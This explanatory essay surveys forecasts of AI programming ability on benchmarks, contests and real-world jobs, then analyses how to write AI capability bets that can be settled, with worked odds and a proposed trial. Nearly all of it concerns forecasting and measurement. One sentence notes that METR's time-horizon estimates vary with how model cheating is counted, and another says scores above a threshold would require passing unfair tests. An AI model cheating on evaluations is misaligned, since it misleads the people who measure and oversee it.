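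Another method is to list what AI still can't do and estimate how long it will take to gain each ability. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and added time for abilities such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. The median estimates add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, all at the 2024 rate of progress. This method depends on the list being complete, and most of the estimates are educated guesses.

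The third method is to pool many people's forecasts, which cancels out errors only if people make different ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through posts and a newsletter from the group AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they may well have shared some errors.

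Accuracy also differs between groups of forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and experienced forecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was among the best calibrated, and a panel of selected "superforecasters" made the least accurate forecasts.

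### The APPS question

One of the oldest forecasts about programming puzzles is Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level…*, which opened on 18 June 2021 and can stay open until 2081. The problems come from the hardest of the three levels in APPS, and the AI has to pass all the tests with its first program. In July 2025, the median of 140 forecasters was April 2027. By October it had moved to late May 2027, and the question was still open.

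The lower quartile was 21 July 2025 in July and 27 September 2025 in October, so about a quarter of the combined probability was on dates that had passed or were about to. Some people had probably not updated old forecasts. Others may have thought that an AI had already scored above 80% but that nobody had published the score.

Published scores on these problems look low, but researchers seem to have largely stopped testing new models on APPS. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 23.3%. The best system in *SEMAG* (March 2026) scored 34.8%, but the paper's APPS results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The archived leaderboard for the introductory problems, in Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*, has no entry after February 2025.

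The new models are far stronger. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 99% of the time on 33 hard LeetCode problems, and those of the small GPT-5.4-mini passed 73% of the time. These are not the APPS problems, but together with the contest results they make it very likely that the best models could score above 80% on APPS, unless faulty tests reject too many correct programs. The forecast of April 2027 can't be checked until somebody runs that test, though the models almost certainly reached the necessary ability sooner. A high APPS score would now be weak evidence of ability, because the problems have been public since 2021.

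Some related questions did get answers. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark…* (2022) asked for the best score on the easiest level in each year from 2022 to 2025. Metaculus shows that the median forecast was too high for one year (11.9%, against a result of 7.1%) and too low for another (42.5%, against 54.5%). Only six or seven people took part.

The 7.1% is also hard to believe, because the archived leaderboard lists a score of 31.9% from July 2022, a month before these questions opened. Whoever settled the question may have used a different list or excluded that system. The accuracy of the forecast depended on which results counted.

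### Ratings and contest ranks

In about March 2025, the forecaster Simon Skade estimated how long AI would take to reach a Codeforces rating of 4000, just above the best human's. He gave it a 10% chance within nine months, 50% within two and a half years and 90% within eleven and a half. Six months later, OpenAI's models solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals, which Skade considered roughly equivalent to a 4000 rating. If he is right, AI reached the milestone about two years before his median estimate. No official rating can confirm this, because Codeforces bars AI from its rounds. One early result also doesn't show that Skade was badly calibrated, since he had given AI a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within nine months.

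Skade concluded that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that contest programming needs less general intelligence than he had thought. He also came to expect much larger achievements sooner. His median estimate had been 12 years until AI started harnessing the sun's whole output, and his new median was 3.3 years until AI could do so. One reader thought the contest was weak evidence for such a change, because contest programs are easy to check automatically.

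Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* set stricter conditions for the same milestone. It required an AI laboratory to announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025, so winning the ICPC would not have been enough. Traders put the chance at 68% in the spring, according to a related page on Manifold, but at 25% in the summer.

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked o3 175th among the world's competitive programmers and an internal model around 50th, in remarks quoted in *We’re doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times…*. He said "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". OpenAI beat every team at the ICPC that September, but it didn't enter AtCoder's algorithm division until 2026. Altman's forecast was about right if a team contest counts, but somewhat too early if only individual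 contests do.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2025

Forecasters made the opposite error on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025, which one of its authors said meant the end of August in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025). Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues extended a trend in two steps, from a model's release date to its rating in human comparisons, and from that rating to its benchmark score (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025). A small group of forecasters on Metaculus predicted when the best score would reach 90% (*When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)*, 2024).

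| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% by the end of August 2025 | 74.5% |
| Median of the 421 people surveyed | Winter of 2024–25 | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 87% by the start of 2026 | 80.9% |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | 90% on 7 January 2026 | 80.9% |

All four forecasts were too early. The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, so *AI 2027* was at least six months early. *Vibe Coding*, published in August 2026, lists a score of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

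How far the forecast missed depends on how many attempts at each task count. The 74.5% comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for the same model in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later. OpenAI's codex-1 had reached 83.9% in May, but that counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

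Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because it believed only 5% to 10% of tasks had errors. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so anyone who predicted 85% or more was in effect predicting that models would pass some unfair tests.

Forecasts that give probabilities can get a more exact score. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 59% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 75% and 85%. They gave 31% to the range from 85% to 90%, 5% to anything higher, 3% to the range from 70% to 75%, and 0.9% to each of two lower ranges. The result, 80.9%, fell in the likeliest range. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each probability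 and what happened, counting 1 for the range that came true and 0 for the others:

(0.59 − 1)² + 0.31² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.009² + 0.009² ≈ 0.27

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 2. Giving each of the six ranges the same chance would score 0.83, so the traders did well. But they made their forecasts less than three months before the deadline, when the best AI score was already in the right range. The survey respondents answered almost a year before the deadline, so ranking them against the traders would be unfair.

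### When AI would take over the job

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Amodei may have been off by only a couple of months.

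The 90% claim set too early a date if it meant all programmers. The later claim can't be judged true or false, because Amodei hedged it with "may" and did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much of the job AI does. Greenblatt notes that Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, while the company's employees estimated they were working only 20% to 40% faster.

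*AI 2027* placed the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it is too early to judge that forecast. The date was earlier than its own forecasters' medians, which were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch after allowing for influences outside their models.

The AI Futures Project has since switched to a milestone that is easier to recognise. It calls an AI an "automated coder" once the company that has it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A year earlier, Lifland had been moving his forecasts later.

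The project also estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. In early 2026 it estimated about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, it estimated 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may be because the August figure leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the 85% prediction.

By August, Kokotajlo was also extending a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. He guessed that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. He was struck that forecasts based on time horizons and company revenue gave him nearly the same date. He chose the inputs to all three forecasts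 himself, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end.

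Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts had been much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026. Others had told her this was a bit high, but after the new result she thought it was about right.

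By November, the best models were completing tasks that take a person about 40 hours of work, so Cotra's January median was too late. Her March guess looks too early, with less than a month of the year left, but it was about the true horizon, which may be longer than METR's tasks can measure. METR's estimates also depend on how it counts cheating, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely for that reason.

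Greenblatt also relied on METR's trend. In autumn 2025, he calculated that it would reach 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview passed both marks in April 2026.

In August, Cotra returned to Planned Obsolescence to check ten forecasts about specific tasks, most of them outside programming. She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the likely tasks, but had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, one of the unlikely ones. She thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics only about on schedule. She pointed out that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy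 to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

### Were people too cautious about puzzles and too bold about jobs?

| | Too early | Too late | About right or undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | | MATH, 2021–23; Skade's rating of 4000; APPS, judged by ability | Altman's "number one"; APPS, judged by published scores |
| Tasks from software work | Four forecasts for SWE-bench Verified | Cotra's January time horizon; Greenblatt's extension of METR's trend | Cotra's March time horizon |
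| Programmers' jobs | Amodei's 90% of code | | Amodei's "essentially all"; the superhuman coder |

The table seems to support the idea, but different people made the forecasts in each row. The forecasts about jobs come from the head of an AI company and from writers known for expecting fast progress. These people would probably have made bold forecasts about puzzles too.

Forecasts from people who predicted several things at once are a fairer check. The 421 people in the survey predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about security puzzles, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Cotra's own forecasts for 2025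 were likewise too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The revenue errors are some evidence against the idea that people overrate AI's practical value, although revenue is only a rough sign of how useful AI is at work and much of it has nothing to do with programming.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend at least as much on the year as on the kind of task. Forecasts of SWE-bench scores for 2025 were too high, while forecasts of time horizons for 2026 were too low.

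The forecasts that people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. Amodei's 90% became famous because it was bold and easy to mock. Hardly anyone talks about *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), in which 489 people took part and correctly judged a win unlikely, giving it a chance of about 1%. The survey is better evidence than any list of well-known predictions because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and counted every answer, including the unremarkable ones.

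Timing also makes cautious forecasters look worse than they should until the dates they forecast arrive. At the end of 2026, a forecast that AI will do something in 2030 can already have proved too late, if AI has done it, but it can't yet have proved too early. A forecast for 2025 can have proved wrong in either direction.

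## Writing a bet that can be settled

Nobody could judge some of these forecasts because the forecasters had not said exactly what would count as success. People who bet money have to agree on that beforehand. Two researchers who made a bet in 2022 wrote unusually detailed terms but regretted most of them.

### The 2022 bet by Barnett and Besiroglu

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against a recent online post, which had claimed a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3:1.

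| Event | What Barnett wrote in a later retrospective |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A single training run uses more than 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would be enough if it lasted another three and a half years |
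| AI scores over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS with one program each | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | This may be easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | He still thought he was right about this one |
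| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

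Barnett could have found most of these flaws in an afternoon. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and downloaded the dataset only after a Google model did unexpectedly well on it. He then noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, which had made the MATH problems look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small, weak model from 2019. DeepMind's AlphaCode paper had already described the faulty tests in APPS, but he missed it.

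The terms also caused arguments long before the deadline. When one reader suggested that GPT-4 had met the MMLU condition, Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published its score on every subject or only the average. Another reader thought that a £900 million British supercomputer would satisfy the $1 billion condition, and Barnett explained that the money had to be spent on a single training run. He wrote that he was considering paying early because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory.

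He and Besiroglu paid because they expected to lose, so nobody had to decide whether two of the seven events had happened. That was generous, but it left the bet's wording untested.

### What the odds require

A person who stakes S to win W breaks even if the chance of winning is

S / (S + W)

Helm-Burger staked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed to be more than 1,500/2,000 = 75% confident that at least two of the events would happen by 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance that at most one would. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose, but that the bet was worth taking at those odds.

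This calculation is easy to get backwards. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* (2025), a post about a bet on US unemployment, describes staking $2,000 to win $1,000 and at first gave the break-even chance as one third. A reader pointed out that it was two thirds.

Combining several events makes the odds harder still to judge. Suppose each of the seven events has a 20% chance of happening by the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that none happens is 0.8^7, or 21%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6, or 37%. The chance that at most one happens is therefore 58%, so someone who thought each event unlikely and bet on that outcome at even odds would have only a small advantage. If each event has a 23% chance, the advantage disappears.

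The events aren't independent, since fast progress would make most of them more likely, but that may not change the result much. If progress is equally likely to be slow, with a 5% chance for each event, or fast, with a 35% chance for each, the chance that at most one happens is 59%. Only a much closer connection between the events would raise it substantially. If all seven always happened together or not at all, the chance would be 80%.

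Some readers complained that the bet did not contradict the post it answered. A person who sees a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years could reasonably refuse a bet that requires 75% confidence in two lesser achievements. Barnett replied that the achievements fell well short of AGI, so such a person should give them a much higher probability than 30%. Both points are fair, so it is hard to infer what someone believes from their refusal to bet. Offering odds close to a stated probability, on the event itself, is the way to test it.

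### The Codeforces percentile market

A market on the play-money site Manifold, *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, comes closer to the question of when AI matches ordinary programmers. Traders bet on what percentage of people on Codeforces will have a lower rating than the best AI agent at the end of each year. The market's creator tried to deal with luck, brute force and human help.

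| Clause | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rating is the median from the past five contests, or the one on the Codeforces website | One lucky round deciding the result | Which of the two applies if they differ, and which divisions count |
| The agent may use resources worth at most $80 per contest | Writing a million programs per problem, as AlphaCode did | Who sets the price when a company uses its own chips |
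| A fully automated agent reads the problems and submits its programs through Codeforces' software interface | A person choosing or fixing the programs | Whether Codeforces would allow it |
| The answer is the percentage of people with a lower rating | Arguments about what "good" means | Whether Codeforces users resemble anybody else |

A model's median rating over five contests still varies a lot by chance. Ratings typically have a standard deviation of 400 points from one contest to the next, which gives the median of five a standard error of about 215 points.

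The third clause mattered most. According to MikeMirzayanov, Codeforces' ban on AI in rated rounds also covers people who enter out of competition. An agent could still attempt old rounds for practice, but a reply on the market's page said that ideally only live entries should count. An agent that followed the rules therefore had almost no way to qualify.

In April 2025, traders on Manifold expected the best agent to outrank about 98% of people at the end of each year from 2025 to 2027. On 21 June, the market's creator clarified that a year without a qualifying agent would resolve to 0%. By July, the forecasts had fallen to 45% for 2025, 59% for 2026 and 68% for 2027. They fell because the market had become a bet on whether somebody would enter an agent in contests that barred it, not because AI had become worse at programming. If a qualifying agent would still beat 98% of people, the 45%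 forecast implies a 46% chance that one would exist (0.45/0.98).

Using another site wouldn't have helped much. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* also bans generative AI from its main series of contests from October 2025, except for translating the problems. A bet that requires an official rating or place should include another way to settle it in case the organisers exclude AI systems.

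### Markets on programmers' jobs

Bets on whether AI can do a programmer's job have a different weakness, which is that the outcome depends heavily on what counts as good enough. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required an AI to take a task in plain English, edit the code, write tests, submit the change and discuss it with managers, all at the level of a new graduate. It did not specify how often the AI had to succeed or who would judge.

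The creator resolved the market NO on 6 January 2026, saying it felt "incredibly close". The creator did not find it useful to give a junior developer's work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and only review the result. A trader, AdamK, objected that this was a new standard and that the best systems probably did as well as the median graduate. The creator replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification, and that the market price was in line with the decision. The price is weak support for the decision, because traders try to predict both what AI can do and how the creator will decide.

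Another trader, IsaacKing, had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a software project that he thought any developer worth hiring could do easily. AdamK asked how many 2019 computer science graduates would have finished it in 80 hours with the same feedback, and considered 80% a very generous upper limit. Neither of them knew the actual percentage, and the terms didn't require a comparison with humans that could have settled the question.

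A clarification from March 2025 made matters worse. The creator had commented that existing AIs could not replace entry-level coders. The site's automatic summary turned this into a rule that, taken literally, no AI could ever have met, because it excludes models "available at the time of resolution".

Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* has the opposite problem, with terms so strict that they nearly guarantee a NO. It resolves NO if a person can do even one economically valuable coding task that AI can't. A legitimate benchmark that AI has not mastered is enough evidence if it contains any task that a person can complete alone. In April 2025 the creator added that an AI agent must be able to replace any developer in all technical work apart from AI research. A trader thought this was the right decision but not what the original terms had implied.

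The market's probability fell from 40% in August 2025 to 8% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Richard Branman*, a page that lists the creator's markets. Over the same period, AI systems won the ICPC World Finals and got much better at long software tasks. The low probability is therefore very weak evidence of how AI compares with a typical programmer.

### Long waits and upfront payment

Helm-Burger's bet had almost eight years to run, and one reader complained that its 33% return was less than an index fund would pay over that time. At 7% a year, $1,500 would grow to about $2,530 by January 2030, while winning the bet would leave him with $2,000. If he had needed to set the money aside, the bet would have been a poor investment even if he was certain to win.

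Long Bets, run by the Long Now Foundation, holds the money. Both sides stake the same amount, and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes and half of the investment income. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* compares this with putting the same stake in a charitable investment fund at 7%. It finds that a bet is no longer worthwhile if it runs for more than six years for someone who is 60% confident of winning, or more than 16 years for someone who is 75% confident. By the same calculation, a two-year bet is worthwhile at only 53% confidence.

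In March 2022, Besiroglu proposed a way to settle long bets early (Tamay, 2022, *Tamay's Shortform*). After a few years, both sides would privately report their current odds to an intermediary. Either side could then end the bet, and the average of the two reports would determine the payment. Suppose they made an even bet of $500 and now report chances of 60% and 80% that the event will happen. The average is 70%, so the side that bet on the event would be owed 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $500 = $200. To discourage false reports, each side would have to accept a further bet at the odds it reported.

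One commenter doubted that people's reported odds would become more accurate while the question couldn't be tested, and recommended betting on something that will happen sooner. That seems the better advice for AI coding, because plenty can be measured within two years.

Waiting to be paid matters even more to people who expect AI to upend the world, since money may be of little use to them by the time they win. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) describes a solution in which the optimist pays first. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of this kind, made by someone who wanted to give more to animal charities.

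The optimist then has to trust the other side to repay. If Caplan could earn 5% a year above inflation, his $250 would grow to about $304 in four years, so he comes out ahead if the chance of repayment is above 61%.

Manheim, who bet that unemployment would rise, called his bet an effective hedge because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. A programmer who bets on AI may likewise get paid just as work becomes scarce, and so might sensibly accept slightly worse odds.

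### Arbiters, secret models and abandoned benchmarks

A recent bet on economic growth has some of the clearest terms of any AI bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The first group wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. At these 4:1 odds, the first group breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

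The bet's terms name the exact government data series. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the third official estimate, and later revisions cannot reopen the bet. The bet settles as soon as its condition is met, and the stakes are adjusted for inflation to preserve their value. The five people divided it into three bets between pairs, so one person can concede without involving the others.

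The bettors are trusting each other to pay, since nobody holds the money. They are also trusting each other to agree on a neutral arbiter, whom they will choose only if a dispute arises, when they are least likely to agree. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* named its adjudicator, the blogger Zvi, at the start. That bet probably needed one, because commenters disagreed about whether an AI trained on old olympiad problems should count, although human contestants practise on them too.

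That bet also allowed models that their developers keep secret. So does Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, which accepts an announcement from any reliable source. Counting such models is reasonable if the bet is about what AI can do at all, but the other bettor can't repeat the test, and the developer's staff may know the result before they bet. A bet about what an employer could use should count only models on general sale.

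A bet on a benchmark is hard to settle when researchers lose interest in the benchmark. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he would probably lose unless something weird happened, "like people stop publishing on all the benchmarks". Researchers more or less stopped publishing on APPS, and his condition required a public document.

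If nobody has published a result, a bet can let either side pay for a test. It can also accept close substitutes, as Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* does by allowing minor variations of its benchmarks. "Minor" needs a definition, because a model's score on the corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, for example, could be quite different from its score on the original.

Extra clauses can also create new arguments. One person who wanted to make the 2030 bet asked for a clause cancelling it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. A reader asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before release would count, and the person who proposed the clause wasn't sure.

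### A two-year bet from January 2022

Suppose two people had wanted to bet in January 2022 on whether AI would match a typical working programmer at new algorithmic problems within two years. Testing a sample of programmers would have cost far more than most people bet, so they would have needed a substitute for that test. The following terms would have been reasonable at the time.

1. The AI side wins if one AI system finishes, on average, in the top half of entrants over ten Codeforces rounds. The entrants stand in for working programmers, and neither side may reopen that choice.
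2. The ten rounds are consecutive ones with at least 5,000 entrants each.
3. The developer shows that the system's training data ended before the first round. The system has no access to the web.
4. The system may submit ten programs per problem within the time limit of the round. There is no limit on computing power.
5. The rounds take place between 1 February 2022 and 31 January 2024, and the results are public by 30 April 2024.
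6. Either side may test a publicly available system at its own expense. If no system has met the terms by the deadline, the sceptic wins.
7. Each side stakes $500, and an arbiter named in the agreement settles disputes.

The sceptic would have won. AlphaCode's contests took place in December 2021, before the bet started, though neither side could have known about them until DeepMind announced them on 2 February. GPT-4 was far too weak. AlphaCode 2 was strong enough, but solutions to its problems had been online for months and Google DeepMind had chosen the rounds, so an arbiter with only the published evidence would have had to reject it. OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived more than seven months after the window closed.

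Quite small changes to the terms would have changed the winner.

| Change to the terms | Deciding result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | No qualifying system | Sceptic |
| Any result announced during the window counts | AlphaCode, top 54.3% of entrants | Sceptic |
| The same, with unlimited submissions | AlphaCode, top 49% of entrants | AI side |
| Any result announced during the window counts, compared with recent users | AlphaCode, top 28% of users | AI side |
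| No rules on training data or the choice of rounds | AlphaCode 2, ahead of 85% of entrants | AI side |

The second and third rows are close enough to the halfway mark that luck could have decided them. A rule like the one in the growth bet would help, such as adding ten rounds if the average place falls between 45% and 55%.

By signing, each side would have accepted the risk of losing in a way it thought unfair. AI may well have overtaken the typical working programmer by January 2024, but the terms gave the win to the sceptic because nobody had run a suitable test of the strongest system. The AI side could have felt cheated by this, since Term 6 let it pay for a test but AlphaCode 2 was not available to the public. If the sceptic had lost, he could have objected to the human standard, since contest entrants might be worse at these problems than professionals.

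### A bet on everyday work in 2027

Contest problems are no longer worth betting on. Understanding AI reports that the organisers of the 2026 AtCoder finals gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. Everyday software work is still uncertain enough to bet on, and the following terms would subject work by AI and by hired developers to the same review.

1. **Projects.** Twenty software projects take part, half of them open-source and half private. From March 2027, their maintainers mark each new issue that they think would take a competent developer between one and eight hours. The first ten from each project enter the trial.
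2. **Assignment.** A computer randomly gives five of each project's issues to the AI and five to developers, which makes 100 for each side.
3. **AI.** Before the first issue arrives, the AI side names a model on general sale and a harness, and cannot change either. Nobody helps the model during the work.
4. **Developers.** Fifty people do two issues each. The organiser draws them at random from people paid to write software, excluding anyone who has worked on the project. They get a paid day to learn the code and work without AI on supervised computers.
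5. **Information.** Both sides get the issue, the code and the documentation, and may ask the maintainers three questions through a coordinator. Neither can see attempts by other people to fix the same issue.
6. **Cost.** The AI may spend an average of $240 per issue at public prices, the same as four hours of a developer's time at $60. Each side has eight working hours per issue.
7. **Review.** The coordinator removes names and times, and puts every description in the same format. Two maintainers, who do not know who did the work, decide whether they would merge the change, and may ask for one revision. A third breaks ties.
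8. **Later faults.** A change counts as rejected if the maintainers have to remove or repair it within 60 days. Unfinished work also counts as rejected.
9. **Result.** The AI side wins if its acceptance rate is no more than five percentage points below the developers'. If the trial is not complete by 31 December 2027, both sides get their stakes back.

METR found that maintainers often reject human work too, so the trial compares the AI with hired developers instead of setting a fixed acceptance rate. Each issue goes to either the AI or the developers, so maintainers don't have to review two solutions to the same problem, where the first might influence their opinion of the second.

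The margin in the last term matters because 100 issues per side is a small sample. If both acceptance rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. Suppose maintainers accept 60 of the developers' changes and 50 of the AI's. The sceptic wins, but the AI's true rate could be anywhere from 24 points lower to 4 points higher.

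If the AI and the developers were equally able, the AI side would win about 78% of the time under the five-point rule, compared with 53% if it had to tie or do better. If the AI's true rate were 35% and the developers' 50%, the AI side would still win about 8% of the time. The bettors should account for this when they choose the odds. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would take nearly 770 issues per side.

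The trial would be expensive for a private bet. The developers' work would cost $24,000, and their day of preparation another $24,000. If two maintainers spend half an hour on each change at $100 an hour, reviews would add $20,000. The AI could cost up to $24,000, bringing the total to about $92,000 before the coordinator's pay. A research group would be better placed to run the trial, with many people betting on the result.

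Both sides could still argue about what the result means. A sceptic who lost could point out that maintainers had already chosen issues of a manageable size, so the AI did not have to work out what a confused customer wanted or plan a year's work. The developers were also new to the code, and they worked without AI, which few programmers do in 2027. The company's own staff, who know the code and have current tools, might have done better.

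If the AI lost, its supporters could blame the maintainers. AI often has a recognisable style, so a maintainer who dislikes AI might reject its good work even with the names removed. The organiser should ask the maintainers to guess who wrote each change. With 200 guesses, chance would give between 43% and 57% correct about 95% of the time, so a higher score would suggest that they could tell. It would not prove bias, because they might have recognised the AI by its mistakes. The agreement should say that the result stands whatever the guesses show, so that the loser can't use them as a reason not to pay.

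The AI side could also object to the harness it had chosen if a better one came out in April. The two sides could disagree about whether a fault that appeared after 50 days came from the change or from something another programmer did later. The arbiter should decide such cases without knowing which side wrote the code.
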